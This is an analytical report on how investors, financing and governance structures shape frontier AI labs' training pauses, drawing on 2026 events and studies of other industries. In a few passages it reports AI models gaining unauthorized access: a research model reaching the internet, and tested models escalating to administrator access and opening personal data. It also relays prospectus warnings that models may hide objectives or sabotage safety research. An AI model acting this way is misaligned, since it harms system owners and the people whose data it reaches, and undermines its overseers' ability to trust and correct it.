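On August 18, before Amodei's essay, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). In this form of training, a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. Yicai reported that OpenAI paused because models were improving too fast for safety systems to keep up.

In the second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

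Both pauses affected research, so OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. At a 12% discount rate, delaying all of its future cash flows by two weeks would lower the company's value by about 0.4%, or $3.7 billion at its last valuation of $852 billion. The 11 days in September would cost another $2.9 billion. These figures are probably too high, because stopping part of the training for two weeks would not necessarily delay every later product by two weeks.

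Share prices are little help in judging how investors reacted to the pauses. A $3 trillion company that owned a quarter of OpenAI would lose about 0.05% of its value from both pauses together. Oracle and SoftBank are smaller and depend more on OpenAI, but even a 1% loss would be too small to distinguish from their normal daily price movements. Pre-IPO futures trade too thinly to show such a small effect.

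Chipmakers' shares could have fallen if investors had seen the August pause as the start of a wider slowdown. Nvidia's shares fell for seven straight trading days up to August 24, but the decline began before OpenAI's announcement. They rose 8.7% on August 27 after the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year. Nvidia's sales outlook evidently mattered far more to its investors than a two-week training pause at one customer.

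OpenAI had a confidential IPO filing with the regulator during both pauses, but it had more at stake in August, when it could still have listed in 2026 and a public admission that its safety systems had fallen behind might have put off buyers. By the start of the second pause, Altman had ruled out a listing that year. The August pause is therefore better evidence that a lab will interrupt training while it is courting investors.

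### Anthropic's delay after its listing

Anthropic postponed work on its next model when its shares had been trading for only 11 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, described the delay and proposed a federal law. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. The company planned to use the extra time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay.

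Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. It was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens who had moved earlier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

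Anthropic's shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed 15.86% higher at $106.45, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a report by the South Korean outlet iNews24. The Nasdaq gained 1.45% that day, so the broader market's gain explains little of the rise.

The gain in Anthropic's shares is not good evidence that investors rewarded the delay. Amodei's essay appeared before trading began, yet more than half of the gain came after the opening jump. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and cybersecurity shares such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 10%. Some investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because they took the discovery as a sign of how capable its models had become.

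The shares were also recovering from a sharp fall. They dropped from just over $97 at the end of their first day to around $86 on their second, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*. The following week they touched $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). They then gained 10.98% on November 27, one trading day before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

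If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future cash flows by six weeks, it would lower the value of the company's operations by about 1.3% at a 12% discount rate. A 16% rise could easily mask a loss that small. The price makes a much larger loss unlikely, because investors who thought Anthropic had given up its lead would hardly have bought so eagerly on the same day.

### What a compulsory wait would cost

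Amodei's proposed law would impose what he calls a speed limit. After training a significantly more powerful model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which its safety and security researchers can use the new model. The wait restricts research, so a lab could still sell the model if other rules allowed it.

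A 60-day wait before using a new model would delay the next one by less than 60 days, because researchers could keep working with the old model. Suppose the new model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the old one did. In 60 days with the old model, they would do work that takes 40 days with the new one, so the next model would arrive 20 days late. If the new model made research three times as fast, the delay would be 40 days.

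The wait would apply to every new model, so the delays would add up. The table estimates their cost using the earlier formula for steadily growing cash flow, with a discount rate of 12% and long-run growth of 6%. It assumes that growth slows in proportion to the slowdown in new models, and that a lab waiting alone loses 10% of its business for every 90 days it has fallen behind after two years.

| Length of wait | Delay to each model | Total delay after two years | Fall in value of operations if all labs wait | Fall if one lab waits alone |
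|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 18 days | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 60 days | 20 days | 73 days | 9.1% | 16.5% |
| 90 days | 30 days | 104 days | 12.5% | 22.6% |

Waiting alone costs a lab a little less than twice as much as waiting with everyone else. In the earlier valuation example, a single three-month halt cost more than four times as much alone as it did when all labs halted together. Waiting acts as a permanent speed limit, which lowers growth every year even if no customers leave, so shareholders could accept a common halt and still object to a common wait.

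These results depend heavily on the link between new models and long-run growth, which nobody has measured. The table also leaves out the better margins and lower accident risk that could make a shared wait cheaper for labs, or even profitable. The 14-day trial costs little under any of these assumptions and delays Anthropic far less than the six-week postponement.

### Whether investors made the labs resist

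The Information estimates that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. In its case against the labs' investors, *Who Can Say No?* argues that capital committed on this scale "will not let the companies slow down either." Taken literally, that is wrong, because OpenAI interrupted training in August while an IPO filing was pending, and Anthropic postponed a model when it had about $900 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing infrastructure.

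A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that labs restrain themselves only when they give up little by doing so. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks each. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and asked Congress to impose a much longer one on everyone. In September, Amodei made the parts of his plan that required the most sacrifice conditional on what rivals and governments did, and Anthropic tells its investors something similar. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is still racing toward superintelligence and drawing others into the race. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes gives up near-term gains to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

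The six-week delay is harder to dismiss as an empty gesture, because no rival had promised to match it. A day earlier, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement with a leap in its Gemini models. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have begun pretraining in November. A shortage of chips or an unsolved technical problem could have caused part of the delay.

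David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the November plan on different grounds. He called it "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, often by burdening competitors. If Sacks is right, Anthropic's support for the law is not evidence that it is willing to give up growth, because its shareholders would gain from the rules.

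According to Parekh, the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small developers. But a company trying to break into the leading group would face the rules just as it became a serious competitor, and labs that already had evaluators and safety staff would find them easier to follow. The waiting period itself is a poor way to protect a leader, because it takes away the advantage of using a new model for research, which is greatest when that model is far better than the lab's last one.

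Share prices are only weak evidence of who would benefit. Rules that locked in the leading labs' advantage should have hurt Meta, which trailed them, but Meta's shares rose on the morning of September 14. Anthropic's call for rules that bind its rivals is also weak evidence of its motives. A lab that cared only about safety would ask for the same thing, because in Gan's model one lab slowing down alone removes far less risk than a common rule does.

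Anthropic faces a harder choice in January. It has promised to extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. By then a rival may have released a stronger model, and Anthropic could lose customers as well as time if it extends the delay.

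## What labs tell investors and who controls their decisions

Ordinary shareholders will have no say when Anthropic decides in January whether to extend its delay. The company disclosed this in its October prospectus, where it also warned investors at length about the dangers of its products.

### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

A prospectus contains risk factors, which are warnings about things that could lower the value of the shares. Their main purpose is to protect the company from lawsuits, because investors can sue over a prospectus that hides an important danger but have a much weaker case if the company warned them. Risk factors do not commit the company to any action, so a lab can warn that its next model may be unsafe and still release it.

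The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," a concern Anthropic acknowledged also exists within the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also warned that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment as they get better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

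Some of the warnings concern past incidents. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Investors learn more from an incident like this than from a general statement that AI could be dangerous.

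The warnings about AI that improves AI are the most relevant to pauses. Anthropic's models write a large share of its code and do some of its safety research, and the company warned that a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into later models. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage about flaws "compounding across successive versions of Claude models" and another in which Anthropic admits that it may notice a sharp acceleration only after it has happened. Yet Mowshowitz concludes that self-improvement is also the company's core business plan, because Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals without it. Shareholders have therefore paid for the work that is most likely to make a pause necessary.

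Anthropic presented being unable to release a model as a loss to the business. It wrote that if it cannot manage these risks, its "ability to deploy the most advanced, capable, and useful AI models" could suffer. It also acknowledged that its success depends on having the best models and that their capabilities may improve faster than its safety measures. These statements don't specify what the company would do if having the best models conflicted with safety.

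The Pentagon dispute is a better guide because Anthropic had already given up business over a safety position. It told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A district court largely sided with the company in August. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case. Investors who bought shares in November knew Anthropic might refuse a large customer again.

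### How much the warnings reveal

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A warning that AI "could" pose such a risk is consistent with that estimate, but it would also be accurate if the probability were one in a million.

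The company's sales material supports this reading. Anthropic's web page for IPO investors featured a quotation about faster scientific progress, economic growth and cures for major diseases. The accompanying video had eleven chapters, including one on "frontier and safety research" and three on customers. The page described the company as dedicated to reducing AI's risks, but an investor who read only that page would have seen little sign that safety might slow the company down.

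Others see the filing as remarkably frank. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to include such extreme warnings. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's legal duty to weigh a public purpose could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. If frank disclosure lowers the share price, a company that did not mean what it wrote would have been tempted to leave it out.

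But the warnings may have cost Anthropic very little. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, so a 1% lower price would have cost the sellers about $0.9 billion. US law limits what buyers can recover over a misleading prospectus to the offering price, so Anthropic could owe them at most roughly $93.5 billion. If the warnings removed even a 1% chance of having to pay all of that, they were worth about $0.9 billion to the company, which might have been reason enough for a lab with no interest in safety to include them.

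Both readings can be right. Anthropic was franker than other companies and more guarded than its own chief executive. The warnings are good evidence of which dangers its lawyers considered serious enough to mention, but much weaker evidence of what the company would sacrifice to avoid them. If Mowshowitz is right that the company understated its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, it probably expected investors to dislike that willingness. That would be a sign that investor pressure affects what a lab says, though not necessarily what it does.

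### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a published commitment to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities got ahead of its safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. The company made this commitment in its original Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023.

The third version of the policy dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it publishes safety goals and regular reports on risk. It committed to delaying development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This commitment would therefore allow a lab in second place to continue development even if it considered the danger very serious.

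Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had become less interested in regulation, and a single company could not meet some of the strictest requirements without help. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors kept going.

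Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing is weak evidence that investors wanted the promise gone, because Anthropic raised money so often that almost any change of policy would have come close to a funding round. The new cash also made a pause easier to afford. Gan's model gives Kaplan's reason some support, because in it slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule.

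The change matters for investor pressure even if investors played no part in it. Under a firm promise, managers can tell shareholders who object to a pause that breaking the promise would damage the company's reputation. Without one, managers have to defend each pause on its merits. Anthropic still announced a delay in November, so the weaker promise has not ruled out restraint.

### Who could order or block a halt at Anthropic

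Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control. The descriptions below come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
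| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Executives normally decide when to train and release a model, so Amodei could start or end a pause without asking shareholders. The board of directors supervises him and could tell him to pause, forbid him to pause, or replace him.

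According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general shareholder vote chooses the other three. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote, so public shareholders cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the IPO, but their shares carry no general vote. If they sold those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but only within the 49.9% that the founders don't hold.

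The trust is an independent body set up to keep the company to its public purpose. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees cannot order a halt themselves, because under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If Amodei refused to stop a dangerous project, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen. Their chosen directors would then need a board majority to overrule him.

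The trust does not always have that majority. In early October one of its four seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over a halt that Amodei opposed, he could have blocked it.

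The trust would also be slow to stop anything. The company has to notify it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees time to respond. But they would have had little time to intervene before the government's June order. They probably have more influence over decisions that take months, such as choosing a chief executive.

It's also uncertain how hard the trustees would push. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four serving in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good-governance body, not an AI safety body. Such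 trustees might be excellent at detecting a conflict of interest but still defer to Anthropic's researchers on whether a model is dangerous.

Shareholders may be able to override the trust. Lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that a supermajority of stockholders could act as a safeguard against the trustees, and that the required majority would increase over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that investors could use this power to change the trust without its consent. That objection is weaker now because the founders hold most of the general vote, so outside investors could not reach any threshold based on that vote without them. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. The trust therefore limits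 the founders only as long as they or the employees want it to.

The founders could lose their control. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the vote of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Public investors would then decide who fills the three shareholder seats, and the trust would keep its four.

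Anthropic's legal form gives directors more freedom to approve a halt. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested choice about this balance, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Shareholders who sued over a three-month pause would therefore probably lose.

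The same law leaves the board free to halt but does very little to make it do so, and it also protects a decision to keep going. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. Customers and members of the public cannot, although the directors are supposed to weigh their interests too. At a listed company, holding $2 million of shares is enough to sue, which was about 22,500 shares at Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20.

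### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. After the October 2025 restructuring, the foundation owned about 26% of the business and could appoint and remove all its directors. Investors and employees owned the rest. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation holds a large financial stake, so a fall in OpenAI's value reduces what the foundation can spend on charity.

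The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model and can stop its release, even if the model passes the company's own safety tests. Anthropic's trust has no comparable power. The committee also oversees safety during development, but the published terms do not explicitly give it the power to stop a training run.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before allowing OpenAI's restructuring. One requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' financial interests. On paper, an OpenAI director therefore has a stronger reason than an Anthropic director to vote for an expensive halt.

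The two boards share most of their members, so the same people can be responsible for both the company's growth and the nonprofit that is supposed to restrain it. The attorneys general required the foundation to have at least two directors, including the chair of the safety committee, who do not also sit on the company's board, but this does not guarantee an independent majority. If the shared directors are reluctant to delay a product, the committee may have to rely on its formal power to delay it.

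The conditions could also change. Law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure made it difficult to go public at a reasonable valuation. Investors could prompt such a request without any votes, since offering too little for the shares would give the company a reason to seek weaker rules. OpenAI's planned 2027 listing will test this, because its prospectus will have to explain the agreement to buyers who may dislike it.

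### Founder and parent control at other labs

Founders also control the votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta although he owns less than 15% of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes at Alphabet. Elon Musk had about 79% of the votes at SpaceX, according to a US regulatory filing from before the company merged with his AI business.

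None of the three has a body like Anthropic's trust, which chooses most of the company's directors. No group of outside shareholders could stop Zuckerberg or Musk from pausing, or force either of them to pause.

At Alphabet, the people who build the models do not control the company. Google DeepMind is one of its divisions, and in 2021 Google ended several years of talks about giving the lab more legal independence. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can recommend a pause, but Alphabet's management can overrule him to protect search or cloud revenue. But that revenue could also support DeepMind through a long pause.

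Unequal voting rights have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with unequal voting rights have also done much better than comparable stocks in their first three years. This suggests that investors will accept having little power if they expect enough growth. It doesn't prove that founder control helps shareholders, because the most promising companies may be the ones able to demand it.

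### What voting control leaves in place

Anthropic created the founders' share partly to insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The share removes the fear of a takeover, which is one of the reasons managers in Stein's model care about today's share price. Issuing new Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%, so the company can raise money repeatedly without risking their control.

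If investors lost confidence during a long halt, they could refuse to buy new shares, and the founders' votes couldn't force them to buy. Some financing that Anthropic has already arranged also depends on progress. AMD has agreed to buy up to another $2.5 billion of stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reach agreed milestones, according to Zinner. A pause that delayed installing those chips would delay the money too. Google will provide up to $10 billion more, subject to conditions.

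Suppliers also have contractual rights that shareholders lack. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Zinner notes that such contracts determine what happens if Anthropic does not pay, but their existence does not prove that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. Mills reports from the prospectus that if Anthropic fails to meet some of its obligations, it could default on others, have to repay debts early and lose access to computing capacity. A halt long enough to cause a missed payment could therefore give creditors much more influence over the company than its shareholders have.

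The founders' own wealth is another source of pressure. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price of $83. In the earlier valuation example, a three-month halt by one lab lowered its share price by 15.6%, which would reduce each founder's holding by $3.1 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so each would lose about $0.6 billion on the shares they plan to keep. The pledge weakens their financial motive to avoid a halt, but $0.6 billion is still a large sum, and they might also worry about having less to give away.

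Employees have made no such joint pledge, and they can leave for a rival. In November 2023, OpenAI employees helped reverse the nonprofit board's dismissal of Sam Altman, a decision that investors had no vote on. The board had said he was not consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Many were waiting for a share sale, at a company valuation of about $86 billion, that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

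The directors had not ordered a halt, and they never explained their decision well, so the employees may have acted more out of loyalty to Altman than concern for their shares. A board that gave clear reasons for a short pause would probably meet less resistance. But the directors had full legal authority and still could not enforce their decision, because the company was worth little without its staff.

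## Evidence from other industries on investor pressure and safety

There are too few frontier labs, and Anthropic's listing is too recent, for anyone to test statistically whether investors make labs less careful. Researchers can run a similar test in older industries, where thousands of factories, shops and mines have to report injuries.

### Earnings targets and injuries

Analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses a forecast even slightly. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed one by a penny, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Managers who expect to fall just short can close the gap by making staff work faster or by spending less on training and supervision.

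*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or just beat their earnings forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 yearly reports from individual workplaces, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). The trade publication OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 suffered an injury at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. That is a difference of about 12%, or nearly five extra injuries a year for every 1,000 workers.

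The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. If being busy had raised both injuries and profits, the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries, but they had fewer. Bad management is also an unlikely explanation, because badly run companies should often miss their forecasts, and those that missed had fewer injuries too. The result is still a correlation, since nobody assigned the forecasts at random.

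The link was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts. Governments often refuse to buy from firms with poor safety records. Investor pressure therefore seems to do less damage when someone else penalizes carelessness. Frontier labs can't count on government customers to do so, because the Pentagon penalized Anthropic for insisting on restrictions.

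These findings apply best to the quiet cuts that Stein's model predicts, such as shortening an AI system's tests to meet a launch date, and not to an open refusal to halt a product. Analysts judge labs mainly on growth, so the equivalent pressure would come from a revenue forecast. Anthropic has not yet reported quarterly results against such a forecast as a listed company.

### Debt, injuries and recalls

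A lab's compute commitments work much like debt. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied how debt affects injury rates, using 43,721 yearly reports from 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. Their main test compared each workplace with itself over time, so permanent differences between workplaces, such as a steel mill and an office, did not affect the result.

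When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Injuries did not predict later debt, so the cost of accidents probably wasn't why companies borrowed.

Cohn and Wardlaw caution that this is not strong evidence of cause and effect, so they also examined three sudden changes in companies' cash: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the credit freeze of 2007 and 2008, and swings in the oil price. For the oil price test, they looked only at oil companies' other businesses, where the oil price should matter mainly through the parent's finances. Injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers the injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%.

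The oil test covers only 19 companies. But the three shocks hit different groups of companies, so a hidden factor is unlikely to have produced the same pattern each time.

Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and nobody can say exactly how much a given measure is worth. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. Research on aligning future models is easy to cut for the same reasons, and its benefits are even harder to measure.

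Debt may also affect customers' safety. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, were more likely to recall products and had more frequent and more severe recalls. They used two sudden drops in industries' cash flow to test whether financial trouble was the cause.

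A recall is the nearest ordinary equivalent of a deployment halt, which makes this result harder to interpret. The number of recalls depends on both how often products are defective and how willing companies are to withdraw them. If indebted companies were reluctant to pay for recalls, the true difference in defects would be even larger than the difference in recalls. These companies still recalled some products despite financial pressure, though regulators can leave them little choice.

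Lenders can add to the pressure directly. Loan contracts usually contain conditions, called covenants, and a borrower that breaks one has to negotiate with its lenders. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after such breaches and attributed this to the cost-cutting that creditors demanded. The same could plausibly happen at a lab that missed payments during a long halt.

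The evidence from other studies is less clear. Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, but Cohn and Wardlaw give this earlier study less weight because it was small and counted inspectors' citations instead of injuries. In a study of airlines, debt was related to accidents only at carriers whose debts exceeded their assets.

Anthropic's large reserves keep it far from that position, so the research on debt is more relevant to what might happen if its growth fell well short of its commitments than to how it behaves now.

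### Investment and innovation after a listing

Economists disagree about whether the stock market makes companies neglect the future. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. Their data on private firms covered more than 400,000 company-years from 2001 to 2011. Private firms invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to changes in investment opportunities.

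The study's most persuasive evidence concerns how much share prices react to earnings news. Where prices barely reacted, listed and private companies responded equally to opportunities. The more prices reacted, the less listed companies responded, while private companies' responses did not change. Asker and colleagues point out that this fits short-termism better than rival explanations, such as managers preferring a quiet life.

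Later work using other data reached different conclusions. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used tax returns from a representative sample of US corporations. It found that listed and private companies invested similarly in physical assets, but listed companies spent roughly 50% more on research and development relative to their assets. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), also found that companies shifted investment toward research after listing and away from it after going private.

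Gilje and Taillard (2016) examined 74,670 natural gas projects in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* and found that private firms responded less to new opportunities than listed companies did, the opposite of Asker and colleagues' result. Private firms adjusted their cheap drilling but sold capital-intensive projects to listed companies, which could raise the money more easily.

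Frontier AI is more like an expensive gas project than an average business, since only a few companies can pay for a large training run. A stock market listing is therefore more likely to speed up capability growth than to leave it short of money. If short-termism did make a lab invest less, the training of future models might be among the first things it cut. That would slow the lab down, which is the opposite of what critics of its investors fear.

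A company's work can also change after it lists. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies that withdraw may have worse prospects, so Bernstein used chance drops in the Nasdaq index. If the index fell in the two months after a company filed, the company was more likely to withdraw, whatever the quality of its research.

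Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, describes Bernstein's study of nearly 2,000 technology companies and about 40,000 patents. In the five years after an IPO, the average quality of a company's patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%. Companies that stayed private continued as before. In a 2011 draft, Bernstein estimated the decline at about 50% and found no change in the number of patents, so companies kept doing research but chose safer, more conventional projects.

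Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave after an IPO, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. Many inventors had become rich and stood to gain less from any future breakthrough. Shareholder pressure may also have played a part, because the decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. Newly listed companies offset some of the loss by hiring new inventors and buying other firms, and purchased patents made up more than a fifth of their portfolios.

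Patents measure novelty, not safety, so these figures can't be applied directly to a lab's safety work. But on Bernstein's account, research that may fail and is hard to explain to shareholders does badly after a listing, and the most ambitious alignment research is of this kind. The founders' control should protect Anthropic better than a chief executive's second title protected the companies in the study, but it does not stop newly wealthy safety researchers from leaving.

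### Safety at listed and private companies

The closest evidence on rare, severe failures comes from coal mining. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) followed 4,257 US mines as they passed between private and listed owners. US inspectors classify each safety violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. When a mine came under listed ownership, violations judged unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, but there was no sign of an increase in the most dangerous category. Deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average, though this figure is probably less reliable because fatal accidents are rare.

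The mines' output per hour also rose by 13.2%, which Gilje and Wittry estimate added $3.19 million a year to profit at an average mine, assuming that wages and hours stayed the same. Violations increased mainly at the mines with the largest productivity gains. If a serious accident would cost the owner $50 million, its annual probability would have to rise by 6.4 percentage points to cancel out the extra profit. An owner could therefore accept a good deal more risk and still expect to make money, especially if much of the harm fell on other people.

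All of these effects occurred in years when coal prices were falling. Shareholders who see profits drop can't easily tell bad luck from bad management, so managers have a strong reason to raise output. If the same is true of AI, the danger would be greatest when growth falls short of investors' expectations. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter was a mild example of such a shortfall.

Gilje and Wittry also found that when the government closed or moved an inspection office, violations and productivity rose at listed mines left much farther from their inspectors, but not at private ones. This suggests that the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be more valuable at a listed lab than at a private one.

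The mining results support only tentative conclusions about AI labs. Only 68 of the 1,411 owners in the sample were ever listed. The changes also appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters, which suggests that private owners took more care when they lived among the miners. Anthropic's founders kept control when the company listed, so it did not have the change of owner that seems to have mattered in coal towns. In a revised version of the paper, Gilje and Wittry describe a relationship between listing and safety but do not claim to prove that one caused the other.

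Studies of a wider range of industries point in the opposite direction. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. Its online appendix gives averages of 7.9 injuries per 100 employees at listed companies and 8.4 at private ones. When the researchers followed the same workplaces over time and accounted for the owners' finances, the gap in injuries per hour worked grew to roughly 15% of the private average.

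Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to scrutiny. Newspapers wrote more about safety problems at listed companies, and when local papers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Regulators also made more unscheduled inspections of listed companies and fined them more for violations. In an interview for Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours*, Liang said listed companies face more pressure to produce profits and growth, but are also better funded and more closely watched.

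Analysts may also help improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's findings, because analysts can ask useful questions about accidents for most of the year and still set a profit target that tempts managers to neglect safety.

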